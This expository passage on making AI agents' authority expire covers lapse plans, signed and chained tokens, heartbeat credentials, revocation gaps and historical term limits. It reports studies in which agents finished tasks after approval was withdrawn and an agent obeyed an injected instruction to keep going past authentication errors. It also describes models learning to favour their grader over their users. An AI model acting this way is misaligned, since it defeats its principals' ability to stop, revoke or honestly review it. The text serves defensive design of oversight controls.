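If a lapse stops the agent completely, its limit falls to zero. All three prefer $2,500 to zero, so they will renew the grant in some form. But if a lapse leaves the agent with an interim limit of $2,500, they will never agree to change it, because the head of the warehouse opposes any increase and the other two oppose any cut. The interim limit then stays, whether the expired limit was $1,000 or $50,000.

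The fallback also affects the terms of a renewal. The more acceptable it is to whoever wants the agent to do less, the more they can hold out for a lower limit. With a fallback of zero, the head of the warehouse would accept any limit up to $4,000, since $4,000 is as far from their preferred $2,000 as zero is. With a fallback of $1,000, they would accept at most $3,000.

This helps explain the deadlock over Section 702. In June the fallback was nine more months of almost the same surveillance, so neither side had to give way. In March it becomes a much narrower power, which should make supporters more willing to accept a warrant requirement. Attaching the extension to the defence bill would change the fallback again, because a vote against the surveillance would also be a vote against the defence bill. According to Sledge, leading Democrats on the intelligence committees want to renew the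 section before the new Congress takes office, while Senator Ron Wyden, who wants a warrant requirement, has never felt so close to real reform.

The model leaves out a good deal, including disputes about who will hold the power rather than how broad it should be. Sledge, for example, attributes the collapse in Democratic support last spring to President Trump's choice of Bill Pulte, a mortgage official, to run the office that oversees the intelligence agencies. Still, a principal can use Oh's point when writing a grant. The fallback should be bearable for a week or two, so that the principal is free to refuse renewal, but too inconvenient to keep for a year. Any reduced authority should therefore have its own expiry date.

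### Why Britain needed a list

In September 2022 the British government introduced a bill under which most of the European Union regulations that Britain had kept after leaving would lapse at the end of 2023 unless ministers saved them or postponed their expiry. Many of these regulations were protections, covering matters such as holiday pay, food labels and aircraft safety.

The government did not know how many of these laws there were. Its public list had about 2,400 entries when it introduced the bill. Further searches raised the total to about 3,700 by January 2023 and more than 4,800 by the spring. If the laws had expired while the government was still relying on the original list, about half could have lapsed without any minister having considered them.

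In May 2023 the government dropped the general expiry. The final act listed just under 600 laws that would end, and all others stayed in force. This is the safer default when the inventory is incomplete, because an overlooked law continues. FERC likewise listed the 53 energy regulations it set to expire in December 2026, and Chemical Facility Security News' *FERC Sends 'Zero-Based Regulatory Budgeting' Final Rule to OMB* (2026) suggests that a rule FERC sent to the White House in November may extend some of them.

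A company that wants to put expiry dates on its software permissions faces the same problem on a smaller scale. It should first list every permission, its owner, and what would stop working without it. If nobody claims a permission, engineers sometimes switch it off for an hour and wait for complaints, which they call a scream test. This works for ordinary services, but it would have failed at Equifax, where nobody noticed that the inspections had stopped. If a permission might belong to a safeguard, someone should trace what it does before anyone switches it off.

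### When the principal cannot renew

Suppose a woman uses an AI assistant to pay her bills and reorder her medicine, under a grant she renews every three months. A week before the next renewal she has a stroke. If the grant lapses, her bills go unpaid while she is in hospital, but if it continues automatically, the assistant spends her money with nobody checking.

The ordinary law of agency doesn't help much. Under the American Law Institute's Restatement, an agent's authority ends once the agent has notice that the principal has died or permanently lost the capacity to act. The woman would lose her agent when she most needed one. The notice rule is harder to apply to a program, which may go on paying for a dead person's subscriptions until somebody cuts off its access.

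The legal remedy is a *durable power of attorney*, a document that gives another person authority that continues if the principal becomes incapacitated. The Uniform Power of Attorney Act (2006), a model for American state laws, makes a power durable unless the document provides otherwise. The act also counts people as incapacitated if they are missing, in prison, or abroad and unable to return. The principal can name successors in case the first agent cannot serve, or have the power take effect only when a future event occurs. The power ends when the principal dies, and an executor or administrator then takes over the estate.

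A durable power is close to the opposite of a self-expiring grant. Under the model act it doesn't lapse over time unless the document sets a limit, because a principal who has lost capacity could not renew it. Other safeguards have to replace renewal. The person holding the power must keep records, act in good faith, and have express permission to make gifts from the principal's property. Relatives or carers can ask a court to review that person's conduct. These safeguards depend on somebody noticing misconduct, and a dishonest relative can do a lot of damage before anyone does.

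The woman can combine the two arrangements. She gives her sister a durable power of attorney with express authority over the assistant, and the assistant's own grant still expires every three months. If the woman falls ill, the renewal request goes to her sister. The sister, who answers to a court, can then check the payments and renew, narrow or end the grant.

Someone has to establish whether the principal, the person the agent acts for, can still make decisions. Bucci and colleagues propose that the software track which of five states the principal is in: normal, temporarily unavailable, impaired, unresponsive or permanently incapacitated. During a short absence, the agent continues under its earlier instructions. If the principal becomes unresponsive, authority passes to a person they named in advance. The software would infer the state from signs such as how often the principal responds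 and whether their behaviour has changed, but Bucci and colleagues leave open who should have the final say.

That gap is serious because someone on a long walking holiday may look unresponsive, and a successor who wants control has a reason to make the principal look that way. A transfer should need confirmation from a person with nothing to gain, such as a doctor, and should reverse when the principal returns. Under the proposal, the system also stops accepting new instructions as authoritative when the principal appears impaired. This protects a confused person from giving money to a fraudster, but it could also stop them from switching the agent off. An order to stop or spend less should take effect whatever the principal's state, except where stopping would be dangerous, as with the medicine.

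### A lapse plan for the purchasing agent

In an invented example, a purchasing agent's two-week grant ends at midnight on 14 May. The manager has not renewed it, and three orders are in transit. The accounts clerk gets the list of those orders from the suppliers rather than from the agent.

| Order | Position on 14 May | What the clerk does |
|---|---|---|
| Cartons, $1,150 | Paid in full; due on 16 May | Checks the delivery with the warehouse and arranges any return |
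| Labels, $480 | Unpaid; due on 19 May | Pays from the firm's ordinary account once the warehouse accepts them |
| Stretch film, $700 | Half paid; the first half is on its way and the rest leaves on 21 May | Asks the warehouse by 18 May whether it needs the rest, and cancels it if the supplier agrees |

The firm owes at most $830 on these orders, and the clerk can refuse any other bill until someone investigates it. Refusing the labels outright would be a mistake, because the supplier accepted that order while the agent still had authority.

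When the grant lapses at midnight, the card stops making payments and the agent's email account stops sending messages. Replies go to the clerk. Suppliers already know the end date. Handling a payment that is still in progress at midnight is a separate technical problem.

What the agent may do next depends on why the grant lapsed:

- If the manager refused to renew it, the agent does nothing more.
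- If someone suspects a fault, the agent also loses access to the firm's records, and the IT contractor keeps a copy of its instructions and memory for the investigation.
- If nobody made a decision, the agent may draft orders for seven days, up to $1,000 in total. The clerk sends and pays for the ones that the warehouse needs.

Drafting is a better fallback for this firm than a grace period with full authority. On the earlier figures, a seven-day grace period gains the firm about $34 per expiry after allowing for unwanted agents. If drafting cuts the cost of an overlooked renewal from $2,000 to $200 of the clerk's time, and the reminders work equally well, drafting gains the firm nearly $70 per expiry. It also prevents an unwanted agent from spending anything. The clerk will also remind the manager, because sending the orders by hand is a nuisance.

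If the manager is away, the finance director can renew the grant once, for two weeks, without widening it. If neither decides by 21 May, the drafting ends too. Restarting the agent after that requires a new grant and a complete renewal file, because its price lists and saved instructions may be out of date.

The clerk should practise the handover before the firm needs it. If the clerk does the ordering without the agent on the renewal file's test day, the firm will also find out whether the clerk has the suppliers' phone numbers and can pay them without the agent's card.

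## Enforcing expiry in tokens and chains of AI agents

The purchasing agent stops at midnight on 14 May only if the services it uses refuse its requests from then on. The card issuer, the email server and the ordering system could each wait for a message from the firm telling them to refuse, but that message can get lost. A capability token avoids this problem because it carries its own expiry time.

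### How a signed token works

The *issuer*, usually an identity server that the principal controls, writes a short text that names the *holder* (the agent), lists what the holder may do, and gives an expiry time. The issuer then digitally signs the text with a private key. The *verifier* is the program at the receiving service that accepts or refuses requests. It already has the matching public key, which can check signatures but not create them.

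When the agent orders $300 of cartons, it sends the token with the order, and the verifier does three things:

1. It checks the signature. If anyone has altered the text, for example to postpone the expiry time, the check fails.
2. It compares the expiry time with its own clock.
3. It checks that the token's scope covers the order.

The verifier can check a token without contacting the issuer, so the check works even when the identity server is down. But the check can't show that the principal has changed their mind, because, as *Overlaying Governance* notes, a token's contents stay fixed once the issuer has created it.

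Anyone who copies a simple token can use it until it expires. *Agent Authenticator* (2026) proposes tying tokens to a key in secure hardware, so a thief would also need the key. Before issuing a short-lived token, the service checks the agent's signature and confirms that its *mandate*, the record of what the agent may do, has not expired.

### When a revocation message goes missing

To revoke a token early, the issuer has to inform every service that might accept it. Liu, Yu and Zhang (2026), in *Revocation Is Not Complete at Receipt*, tested what happens when the revocation message gets only part of the way. They used eight gateways, which are programs that admit or refuse an agent's calls to its tools, and two receivers that each passed messages on to four of the gateways.

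Both receivers acknowledged and stored the revocation, but a staged network fault stopped one of them from passing it on. Its four gateways then accepted all 112 calls sent to them, out of 225 in total, and every accepted call changed a file or a database. Once the fault was gone and the revocation got through, the gateways refused all 225 calls.

Liu and colleagues also let an agent running on the older model GPT-4.1 mini choose its own calls. With the revocation in force everywhere, the agent made 31 further calls across 20 runs, and the gateways refused them all. With the fault, it made 344 further calls, which caused 145 changes. These figures measure how much can go wrong after such a fault, but not how often such faults happen.

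The study did not test expiry as a remedy, but expiry should help, because a gateway that can't receive messages can still check its clock. If the token had ten minutes left, the gateway would accept it for at most ten more minutes, plus any clock error. This works only if the gateway checks the token's expiry time at every call, because a gateway that checks once and remembers the answer can go on accepting an expired token.

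### How refresh tokens remove the end date

Short lifetimes would be tedious if a person had to approve every new token. OAuth, the standard many web services use to let one program act on a person's account, therefore allows the issuer to give out two tokens. The *access token* lets the program use the service and typically lasts minutes or hours. The *refresh token* usually lasts much longer, and the program can exchange it for new access tokens without anyone's approval.

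A one-hour access token combined with a refresh token that never expires amounts to permanent authority. In a 30-day month, the agent could exchange the refresh token for a new access token about 720 times without any person deciding to renew the grant. The issuer can refuse the next exchange after someone revokes the grant, but nothing makes the principal reconsider it.

The issuer should therefore record when the grant ends and never issue a token that expires later. If the purchasing agent's grant ends at the end of 14 May and the agent asks for a 24-hour token at 09:00 that day, it should get one that expires at midnight, 15 hours later. Some systems instead restart the refresh token's term each time a program uses it, so the token of an agent that works every day in effect never expires.

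### Passing on authority without lengthening it

Macaroons, a kind of token that Google researchers introduced in 2014, let an agent attenuate its token (reduce the authority it grants) before handing it to a helper, without contacting the issuer.

The service starts with a secret key K and computes a code from the token's identifier:

s₀ = HMAC(K, identifier)

HMAC is a function that combines a key and a text into a short code. Nobody can compute the code without the key, or work out the key from the code. To add a restriction c₁, the holder uses the current code as the next key:

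s₁ = HMAC(s₀, c₁)

The holder gives the helper the identifier, the restriction c₁ and s₁, but keeps s₀. The helper can add another restriction in the same way but cannot remove c₁, because that would require s₀. The service has K, so it can recompute every code and check that every restriction is met.

Suppose c₁ is "before 14:00" and the helper adds "before 18:00". The token still stops working at 14:00, because both conditions must be true. A holder can therefore shorten a macaroon's lifetime but can't lengthen it. Unlike the signed token described earlier, a macaroon can be checked only by a service that knows the secret key.

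Tallam, who regards macaroons as the closest ancestor of the five-plane architecture, applies the same rule to chains of AI agents. If τᵢ is the lifetime of a capability at one link, the lifetime at the next link must satisfy

τᵢ₊₁ ≤ τᵢ

*AIP* (2026), a proposed identity protocol for agents, enforces a similar rule in the token itself. If an agent tries to extend the expiry time when it delegates, the token fails verification.

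### A chain from 24 hours to 30 minutes

Suppose the wholesaler gives its purchasing agent a 24-hour token on 5 May to coordinate the day's work. The purchasing agent delegates authority for four hours to a negotiating agent, which delegates authority for 30 minutes to a worker agent that collects quotes.

| Token | Issued | Length | Its own end | When it stops working |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firm to purchasing agent | 09:00, 5 May | 24 hours | 09:00, 6 May | 09:00, 6 May |
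| Purchasing agent to negotiating agent | 10:00, 5 May | 4 hours | 14:00, 5 May | 14:00, 5 May |
| Negotiating agent to first worker | 11:00, 5 May | 30 minutes | 11:30, 5 May | 11:30, 5 May |
| Negotiating agent to second worker | 13:45, 5 May | 30 minutes | 14:15, 5 May | 14:00, 5 May |
| Purchasing agent to a late helper | 07:00, 6 May | 4 hours | 11:00, 6 May | 09:00, 6 May |

The second worker and the late helper show why comparing durations is not enough. Four hours is less than 24, so the late helper's token satisfies Tallam's inequality, but it expires two hours after the firm's grant does. A service that checked only the last token would let the helper work for those two hours.

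A token should stop working at the earliest end time in its chain. If link *i* starts at time *t*ᵢ, that is

min(t₀ + τ₀, t₁ + τ₁, …, tₙ + τₙ)

*The Agent Operating System (AOS)* (2026) gets this result by comparing end times, not durations, when one agent delegates to another, and Tallam's procedure does so by removing expired capabilities from every link before each decision. In *AGENTCAP* (2026), the verifier checks the tokens from last to first and accepts the request only if every link is valid at that moment, without relying on any earlier finding that the chain was valid.

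Clock errors shift these times slightly. Suppose every clock is within one minute of the true time. An issuer whose clock is a minute fast writes an end time that is a minute late, and a verifier whose clock is a minute slow accepts the token for another minute after that, so the token lasts two minutes too long. The opposite errors end it two minutes early. The error does not grow with the length of the chain, because the verifier compares all the end times with one clock. Two minutes hardly matter for a four-hour token, but a five-minute token could last anywhere from three to seven minutes.

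The second worker may have collected only three of its five quotes when the chain expires at 14:00. A new token would let it finish, but Surapani and colleagues warn that reauthorising an agent in the middle of a job may not re-establish what the authority was for. *AIP* requires every delegation to include a stated purpose, which the parent can check before issuing another token.

Time limits do not prevent an agent from duplicating a budget. If the purchasing agent has $1,000 left and gives each of three helpers a $1,000 limit, no helper has more than the purchasing agent, but together they can spend $3,000. *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* therefore requires the helpers' budgets to add up to no more than the parent agent has left.

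A helper may also have two parents, as when the purchasing agent and a sales agent share a program that checks prices. Liu, Yu and Jiang (2026) argue in *VERA* that ending one parent's grant should leave the other's in force. In their replayed workflows, stopping everything below a withdrawn grant would have wrongly cut off a shared agent in 320 cases. The price checker can avoid this by holding a separate token from each parent. The verifier must then evaluate each token separately, or the price checker could combine the purchasing agent's right to spend with the sales agent's later expiry date.

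### Credentials that need a heartbeat

If the firm shuts down the purchasing agent, a helper with a one-hour token may keep working for most of an hour. Deochake (2026), in *Heartbeat-Bound Hierarchical Credentials*, proposes a credential that works only while the parent keeps confirming it:

1. The parent signs a short, time-stamped message, called a heartbeat, every ten seconds.
2. The helper includes a recent heartbeat in each request.
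3. The verifier checks the signature with the parent's public key, which it has stored, and refuses any heartbeat more than 30 seconds old.

When the operator stops the parent, the heartbeats stop too. The helpers soon lose access, even if nobody can reach them or the verifier. An orphaned helper can act for at most

W + Δ + ε

where W is the maximum age of a heartbeat, Δ the interval between heartbeats, and ε the clock error. With an error of up to one second, the limit is 30 + 10 + 1 = 41 seconds.

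Deochake tested the idea on five workers running GPT-4o mini, an older model. With ordinary one-hour tokens, the workers made 175 more calls in the 44.7 seconds after their parent stopped. At that rate, they would have made about 14,000 in an hour. With heartbeats, they made 48 calls in 11.9 seconds and then none. In a separate test with four levels of agents, stopping the top agent cut off the other 48 agents within 16 seconds.

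The main drawback is that a network problem can stop helpers that the firm still wants. In a simulation that lost 10 percent of heartbeats at random, verifiers wrongly refused 0.15 percent of requests. Cutting the maximum age from 30 seconds to 10 raised this to 1.11 percent. Real outages often lose many messages in a row, which would stop every helper that depends on the connection. A slow clock can also let orphaned helpers act for longer. When a verifier's clock was 30 seconds behind, they could act for 70 seconds instead of 40.

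Anyone who steals the parent's signing key can forge heartbeats until the verifiers start rejecting that key. Deochake proposes keeping the key in secure hardware. Grants that rely on heartbeats still need an expiry date, because a forgotten agent can keep sending heartbeats for years.

### Work that a service has already accepted

An expired token stops new requests, but it may not stop work that a service accepted earlier. *Authorization Revocation for Long-Running AI Agents* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) gives the example of a task that leaves a message in a queue and a reservation with an outside provider. After the operator cancels the task, revokes its token and sees its process exit, a remote worker can still pick up the message and complete the reservation.

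| What the operator knows | What may still happen |
|---|---|
| The service accepted a request to cancel | The work continues, or a helper finishes it |
| The agent's process has exited | A remote task or scheduled job runs |
| The issuer has revoked the token | Another credential created from it still works |
| One provider has no work pending | A message arrives from another provider |

Expiry has similar gaps. If the purchasing agent queues an order at 23:50 and the queue checks its token only on entry, the order may go out at 06:00 the next morning, even if the token has expired by then. Zhu and Wang accept expiry as proof that work has ended only if the clocks are reliable, any error is bounded, and the expiry covers everything derived from the original grant.

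Shutting down the remote worker may also stop work it is doing for somebody else. Zhu and Wang instead propose a *cut* followed by *fences*. The cut prevents anyone from issuing more authority under the old grant. A fence at each service then blocks any lasting change that still depends on that grant. The system also has to account for every queued job, message in transit, and change made before the fence went up. If it can't, it reports that work remains or that the outcome is unknown, and it never treats a lack of response as proof that the work has stopped.

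Zhu and Wang tested their program in 17 cases:

| Case | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The operator only cancels the task | 2 | The late action goes through |
| A cut without a fence | 1 | The late action goes through |
| A cut and a fence | 2 | The service refuses the late action |
| A restart, or an outdated process still running | 2 | The service refuses the late action |
| Work moved to another valid grant | 1 | The work continues under that grant |
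| Actions accepted before the fence | 1 | Closed, once the system has accounted for both actions |
| A job or message known to be unfinished | 2 | Not closed |
| A missing fence, or a provider that reveals too little | 2 | Unknown |
| Incomplete approval, or invalid or conflicting records | 4 | The system rejects the attempt |

All 17 results matched the predictions. The first three rows are the most useful to compare, because the same kind of scheduled action went through until there was a fence to stop it. The tests used a local program with simulated services, so they don't show that real suppliers provide fences. If a supplier's website offers only a "cancel order" button, the accounts clerk should treat the result as unknown until the supplier confirms it.

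Restoring old software can also bring back authority that has ended. *Authorization for Self-Modifying AI Agent Populations* (Zhu and Wang, 2026) proposes treating a restored agent as new, so that it doesn't recover a revoked grant or a budget it has already spent. Services can enforce this only if they keep records of revocations and spending outside the agent's own files.

### Checking authority at the moment of effect

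Suppose the purchasing agent checks its approval at 23:58, prepares a payment and submits it at 00:01. That check is too early, and even one made immediately before the payment leaves a gap in which the approval may end.

Santos-Grueiro's *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* proposes *commit-time authorisation*, which closes the gap by checking authority in the same indivisible step that makes the change permanent. The service must find one complete, current justification for that exact action. It may not, for example, combine a current approval for an old version of an order with a revoked approval for the new version.

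If the card issuer worked this way, it would accept a payment recorded before midnight and refuse one recorded after. This is harder when one service keeps the approvals and another makes the payments, because neither can update both records in one step. Santos-Grueiro solves this with a single-use reservation for the exact payment. With a ten-second reservation and clocks accurate to within one second, the payment can go through at most 12 seconds after the approval service issues the reservation. If the principal withdraws the approval during that time, the payment may still succeed. *Agent Control Protocol* (2026) also uses single-use tokens for exact actions, and these expire after a short time even if unused.

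Santos-Grueiro found 17 published security advisories describing flaws, all since fixed, that caused mismatches between approvals and actions in Cursor, OpenClaw and Claude Code. In 12 cases, the product did something the approval had never covered, such as running a command with arguments that the user could not see. In the other five, the approval stayed in force after a relevant change, such as somebody rewriting an approved script before the product ran it. Thirteen of the 17 advisories concern OpenClaw, so the set provides little evidence of how common the problem is across products.

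#### Do agents respect a withdrawn approval?

Santos-Grueiro also tested five models on 18 service tasks. The instructions allowed a change only while the owner's approval and the conditions under which the owner gave it still held. Partway through, the owner withdrew the approval or changed one of those conditions. The agents received either no signal, a notice that this had happened, or a tool for checking the current status.

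The table gives the number of runs in which the agent finished the task without authority, on a service that did not check authority itself. Each condition had 36 runs, except for Claude Fable 5, which has fewer because its provider's safety filter refused some.

| Model | No signal | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma 4 31B | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 25 | 1 | 2 |
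| Claude Fable 5 | 17 of 22 | 0 of 23 | 17 of 27 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 30 | 0 | 22 |

In 22 of the 36 "no signal" runs, the agent's tools could not have revealed the change. In the other 14, an ordinary read would have revealed it, but GPT-5.6 Sol still finished without authority eight times and Sonnet nine times.

A notice worked very well for the three stronger models. The status tool helped much less, mainly because most agents didn't use it. GPT-5.6 Sol checked the status after the change in 34 of 36 runs, while Sonnet checked in 12. In 12 of Qwen's 15 unauthorised runs with a notice, the notice came too late because Qwen had already sent the final request together with the preparation.

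Even a perfectly obedient agent can't always stop an action in time. In tests with LangChain, a popular toolkit for building agents, a person approved a pending action and the software carried it out without calling the model again. All 28 writes went through after the authority for them had changed. When Santos-Grueiro added a check at execution, the software blocked all 28 in matching tests.

An attacker can also instruct the agent to ignore its limits. In one of Deochake's tests, an agent received an injected instruction to continue despite authentication errors. With only application-level safeguards, it made 20 successful calls after its authority had ended. With heartbeat credentials, it still tried to continue, but the service refused all ten attempts.

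The wholesaler should therefore tell the agent when its term is about to end, so that it can finish its work in an orderly way, but leave enforcement to the services the agent uses. An agent can still do useful work after a service refuses it. In Santos-Grueiro's coding tests, GPT-5.6 Sol, Fable and Sonnet lost permission to publish to the live system in 12 runs. In 11 of those runs, after the service refused them, they published to a separately approved test system, as their instructions allowed.

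Santos-Grueiro's software added less than a millisecond on average to a process that took 47 to 57 milliseconds. This is the extra time compared with a simpler program that enforced the same policy, so it doesn't include all the time spent checking authority.

Almost none of the 100-millisecond reservations succeeded when 16 workers shared one client program, because the workers took about 342 milliseconds to use a reservation. Giving each worker its own process raised the success rate to about 95 percent, as long as the workers were not all trying to change the same record.

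### What agent protocols require

The main agent protocols leave much of this to the firms that use them. The Model Context Protocol (MCP) connects agents to tools, and Agent2Agent (A2A) connects agents to each other. According to *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents*, both standardise how services identify agents and set broad scopes, but neither ties authority to specific operations.

*Overlaying Governance* reports that MCP requires OAuth 2.1, a revision of OAuth. OAuth recommends that issuers state how long an access token lasts, but sets no maximum. The JSON Web Token, a widely used token format, has an expiry field, but its basic standard makes it optional. A firm can therefore follow these standards and still give an agent a token that lasts for years.

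Cancelling a task doesn't fill the gap, because neither MCP nor A2A guarantees that all the underlying work has stopped. According to Zhu and Wang, MCP treats cancellation of a long-running task as a status change that may take time to have an effect, and an A2A cancellation is only a request that the other agent try to cancel the task.

Several 2026 proposals are stricter:

| Proposal | Rule |
|---|---|
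| Tallam's architecture | Every delegation must have a finite term |
| *AIP* | A delegation cannot extend the expiry time; lifetimes under an hour preferred |
| *The Agent Operating System (AOS)* | A delegation cannot end later than its parent |
| *Agent Control Protocol* | Each approved action gets a short-lived, single-use token |

*Agent Credential Attestation Protocol (ACAP)* (Yakung, 2026) proposes short-lived tokens that include a fingerprint of the person's original instruction and cannot outlive their parent token. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a non-binding working document that anyone can submit to the body that develops internet standards. Internet-Drafts expire after six months unless updated, and this version was due to expire on 27 September 2026.

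Until such rules become common, the wholesaler should test each service before relying on it. It can give the agent a five-minute token with a $10 limit, then have it queue one small order to run after ten minutes and try to place another after the token has expired. If either order goes through, the service needs another safeguard, such as a card that stops working on the same date as the grant.

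## Fixed terms of office and the prolonging of temporary power

A token that expires on time protects the wholesaler only if nobody reissues the same authority right away. Governments have dealt with this problem for much longer than software engineers have, because officials whose terms are ending often want to stay and can sometimes influence the decision. The prospect of another term also changes how officials use their power during the current one.

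### Judges and governors who face another vote

An official who can serve again has a reason to please whoever grants the next term. Whether this helps the principal depends on what the person granting the term can see.

Huber and Gordon (2004), in *Accountability and Coercion*, studied trial judges in Pennsylvania, who face a yes-or-no vote every ten years, with no opponent on the ballot. Voters know almost nothing about these judges and hear of them mainly when something goes wrong. A robber who reoffends after a short sentence gets into the news, but a prisoner who serves a year too long is hard to distinguish from the many other convicts who say their punishment was too harsh. Huber and Gordon therefore predicted that all judges, not only lenient ones, would become harsher as the vote approached.

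The study covered 22,095 Pennsylvania sentences for aggravated assault, rape and robbery from the 1990s, and controlled for the official guidelines, the defendant's age and sex, and whether the defendant pleaded guilty. Pennsylvania's judges don't all face the voters in the same year, which helps to separate the effect of a coming vote from general changes in sentencing. Depending on the model, judges about to face a vote gave sentences 2.9 to 4.3 months longer than judges who had just won one. The median sentence was about 12 months. The lowest estimate comes from comparing each judge's sentences at different points in a term. Because some sentences were already at a limit, the average change in actual sentences was about two-thirds of these estimates.

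Across all the cases, Huber and Gordon attribute between 1,818 and 2,705 years of extra prison time to the coming votes. The higher figure is 5.9 percent of all the time the judges imposed. Some of the effect may be due to experience, since it falls to between 1.5 and 2.4 months when the model includes a judge's years on the bench. But even the most punitive judge in the data became harsher near a vote, by an estimated 2.5 to 2.8 months, so judges were not just moving towards the views of the average citizen.

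Trial judges nearly always keep their seats, but as with fund advisers, a high renewal rate doesn't mean they are free of pressure. Gersen and Stephenson, in *Over-Accountability*, describe the general problem that a rational but poorly informed principal may reward bad actions, in which case a stronger check makes the agent behave worse.

Besley and Case (1995), in *Does electoral accountability affect economic policy choices*, compared American governors between 1950 and 1986 who could run again with those barred by a term limit. Democratic governors taxed and spent more when the limit applied, and according to the published abstract, the resulting fiscal cycle lowered state income. Voters might sometimes want higher taxes and spending, but a fall in income is harder to defend.

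The difference between governors who could run again and those who could not later faded. Alt, Bueno de Mesquita and Rose, in *Disentangling Accountability and Competence in Elections*, explain this by separating two effects of about equal size. Economic growth was higher, and taxes, spending and borrowing costs were lower, under governors who could run again. The same was true of governors in a later term compared with those in their first, because they had gained experience and had already won re-election. Early in the period, many states allowed only one term, so governors who could not run again were also new to the job. Under a two-term limit, such governors have already been re-elected once, and their greater competence offsets some of the effect of not facing another election.

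Term limits can also give voters information about politicians. Smart and Sturm argue in *Term Limits and Electoral Accountability* that politicians with less to gain from re-election follow their own preferences more openly, so voters can more easily remove the ones they disagree with. In their model, this can make a two-term limit better for voters than no limit.

### One long term

The European Court of Human Rights hears complaints against governments. Each member state has one judge, whom a parliamentary assembly elects from three candidates nominated by that state's government. Until 2010, judges served six-year terms and could seek re-election, so a judge who wanted a second term needed a nomination from a government that might be a defendant in the judge's own court. Protocol 14, an amendment to the court's founding treaty, replaced this with a single nine-year term. Its stated aim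 was to strengthen the judges' independence.

*The Impartiality of International Judges* (Voeten, 2008) analysed dissents at the court and found some evidence that judges with insecure careers were more likely to favour their own government when it was a party, though a judge's policy views mattered more. The reform removed only part of the insecurity, since a judge who leaves at 55 still needs another job, and the government may decide who gets the best ones at home. Judges also stay until someone replaces them, so a government that is happy with its judge can keep that judge a few months longer by delaying its list of candidates.

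The drawback is that a poor judge stays for nine years unless the other judges vote by a two-thirds majority to dismiss them. That is acceptable for someone whose job includes ruling against the people who nominated them. The same protection would be a bad idea for a governor, and a worse one for a purchasing agent, because the firm wants the agent to obey it.

### An agent that has learned to pass its reviews

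An AI agent can develop the same fault as a judge who becomes harsher to keep the job, even if the agent doesn't want to keep anything. If its vendor trains it on the results of customers' reviews, or if customers renew only the versions that review well, the agents that remain will be good at whatever the reviewers notice. For example, if warehouse managers always notice a late delivery but rarely notice a high price, their renewals will favour agents that pay too much for speed.

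In July 2026, Højmark and colleagues at the safety laboratory Apollo Research and at OpenAI published *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, a direct test of whether training can teach a model to please its grader. They took versions of OpenAI's older model o3 from different stages of a single training run that included no safety training. They taught each version that its grader and its users or developers wanted different things, then looked at which it followed. The later versions followed the grader more.

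The experiment used beliefs that the researchers had planted and a model without safety training, so it doesn't show how a commercial purchasing agent would treat a customer's monthly review. But it does support the comparison with judges, because it shows that a model can learn to distinguish what its grader wants from what its users want, and that more training can make it favor the grader.

The comparison does not extend to timing. Pennsylvania's judges grew harsher as elections approached because a near vote mattered more to them than a distant one. A model whose software stays the same has no such reason to behave differently in the fourth week of a grant than in the first, unless it receives information that a review is coming. It may respond to signs of the review itself, such as a batch of ten standard test orders arriving together. The accounts clerk should therefore draw the evidence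 from the whole month, mix test orders with real ones, and withhold some of the questions from the vendor.

Varying the questions may not be enough if the vendor trains on all of them. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics*, a mathematical framework published in December 2026 by van der Weij and colleagues, predicts that more varied training, with the same amount of computing, favours strategies that work everywhere, including seeking reward. Some checks are worth more if their results never reach the people who train the model.

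If the firm copied the European court and gave each version of the agent one term with no renewal, the pressure would pass from one version to the next, because both would come from the same vendor, who would have seen how the earlier one did. A single term makes more sense for an AI system that checks other agents. If the purchasing manager decides whether to keep the program that audits the purchasing agent, the manager will prefer a program that finds nothing wrong. The finance director could instead install the auditing program for a fixed year that the manager can't shorten, and keep the power to remove it for a proven fault.

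### Machiavelli on the six-month dictatorship

In a crisis, one of the Roman Republic's two consuls, its annual heads of government, named a dictator who could act without consulting anyone and punish without appeal. The dictator served for six months at most, and less if the crisis ended sooner. Niccolò Machiavelli examined the office in the *Discourses on Livy*, written around 1517, because an earlier writer had blamed it for Rome's later tyranny.

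Machiavelli disagreed (book I, chapter 34), arguing that the dictatorship did Rome only good as long as the Romans granted it lawfully. The term was short, and the dictator could deal only with the emergency that had prompted the appointment. He could not abolish the Senate or change the constitution. Machiavelli thought ordinary procedures were too slow for a sudden danger, so a republic without a lawful shortcut would have to break its own laws to survive. People would then get used to breaking them, and would later do so for worse reasons. Caesar used the title of dictator to rule for life, but Machiavelli thought his power did not come from the title and that he would have found another if that one had not existed.

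The next chapter takes up a counterexample. In 451 BC the Romans freely chose ten men, the Decemvirs, to write down the laws, and within two years the ten had become tyrants. Machiavelli blames the length of their term, since he thought unrestricted authority for a year or more was always dangerous. He also blames the lack of other officials to check them. A dictator governed alongside the consuls, the Senate and the people's tribunes, but for the Ten the Romans had suspended the consuls, the tribunes and the right of appeal, which left nobody who could object.

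The story also shows how the holders of a temporary office can prolong it. When the first year ended with the laws unfinished, the Romans agreed to elect a second board of ten. Appius Claudius, the leading member of the first board, presided over the election and declared himself elected. When the second year ended, the Ten held no election and stayed in office.

In the Discourses (book III, chapter 24), Machiavelli describes how a sensible decision set a harmful precedent. Publilius Philo was besieging a Greek city near Naples and was close to victory when his year as consul ran out, so the Senate let him keep his command instead of sending a replacement. Later Senates did the same for other generals, more often as the wars moved further from Rome. As a result, fewer men gained experience of command, and soldiers who served one general for years became loyal to him and forgot the Senate.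 Sulla, Marius and eventually Caesar could therefore find armies willing to march against their own country. Machiavelli admits that Rome would have conquered more slowly without the extensions, but he thought it would also have lost its freedom later.

The damage came from the extensions together, though each Senate could have defended its own decision. A review that considers only the next term will miss this kind of harm, so somebody also has to look at the combined effect of all the extensions.

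### Emergencies that the president renews

Congress passed the National Emergencies Act in 1976 to stop national emergencies from lasting for decades. When the president declares an emergency, he or she can use special powers in other statutes, such as the power to freeze foreign assets. The emergency ends after a year unless the president publishes a notice during the last 90 days of that year that it will continue.

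The president therefore both holds the power and renews it. Roughly fifty emergencies were in force in 2025. The oldest dated from November 1979, after Iranian students seized the American embassy in Tehran. Iran released the hostages in January 1981, but presidents of both parties kept renewing the emergency for more than four decades because it had become the legal basis for sanctions and for settling claims.

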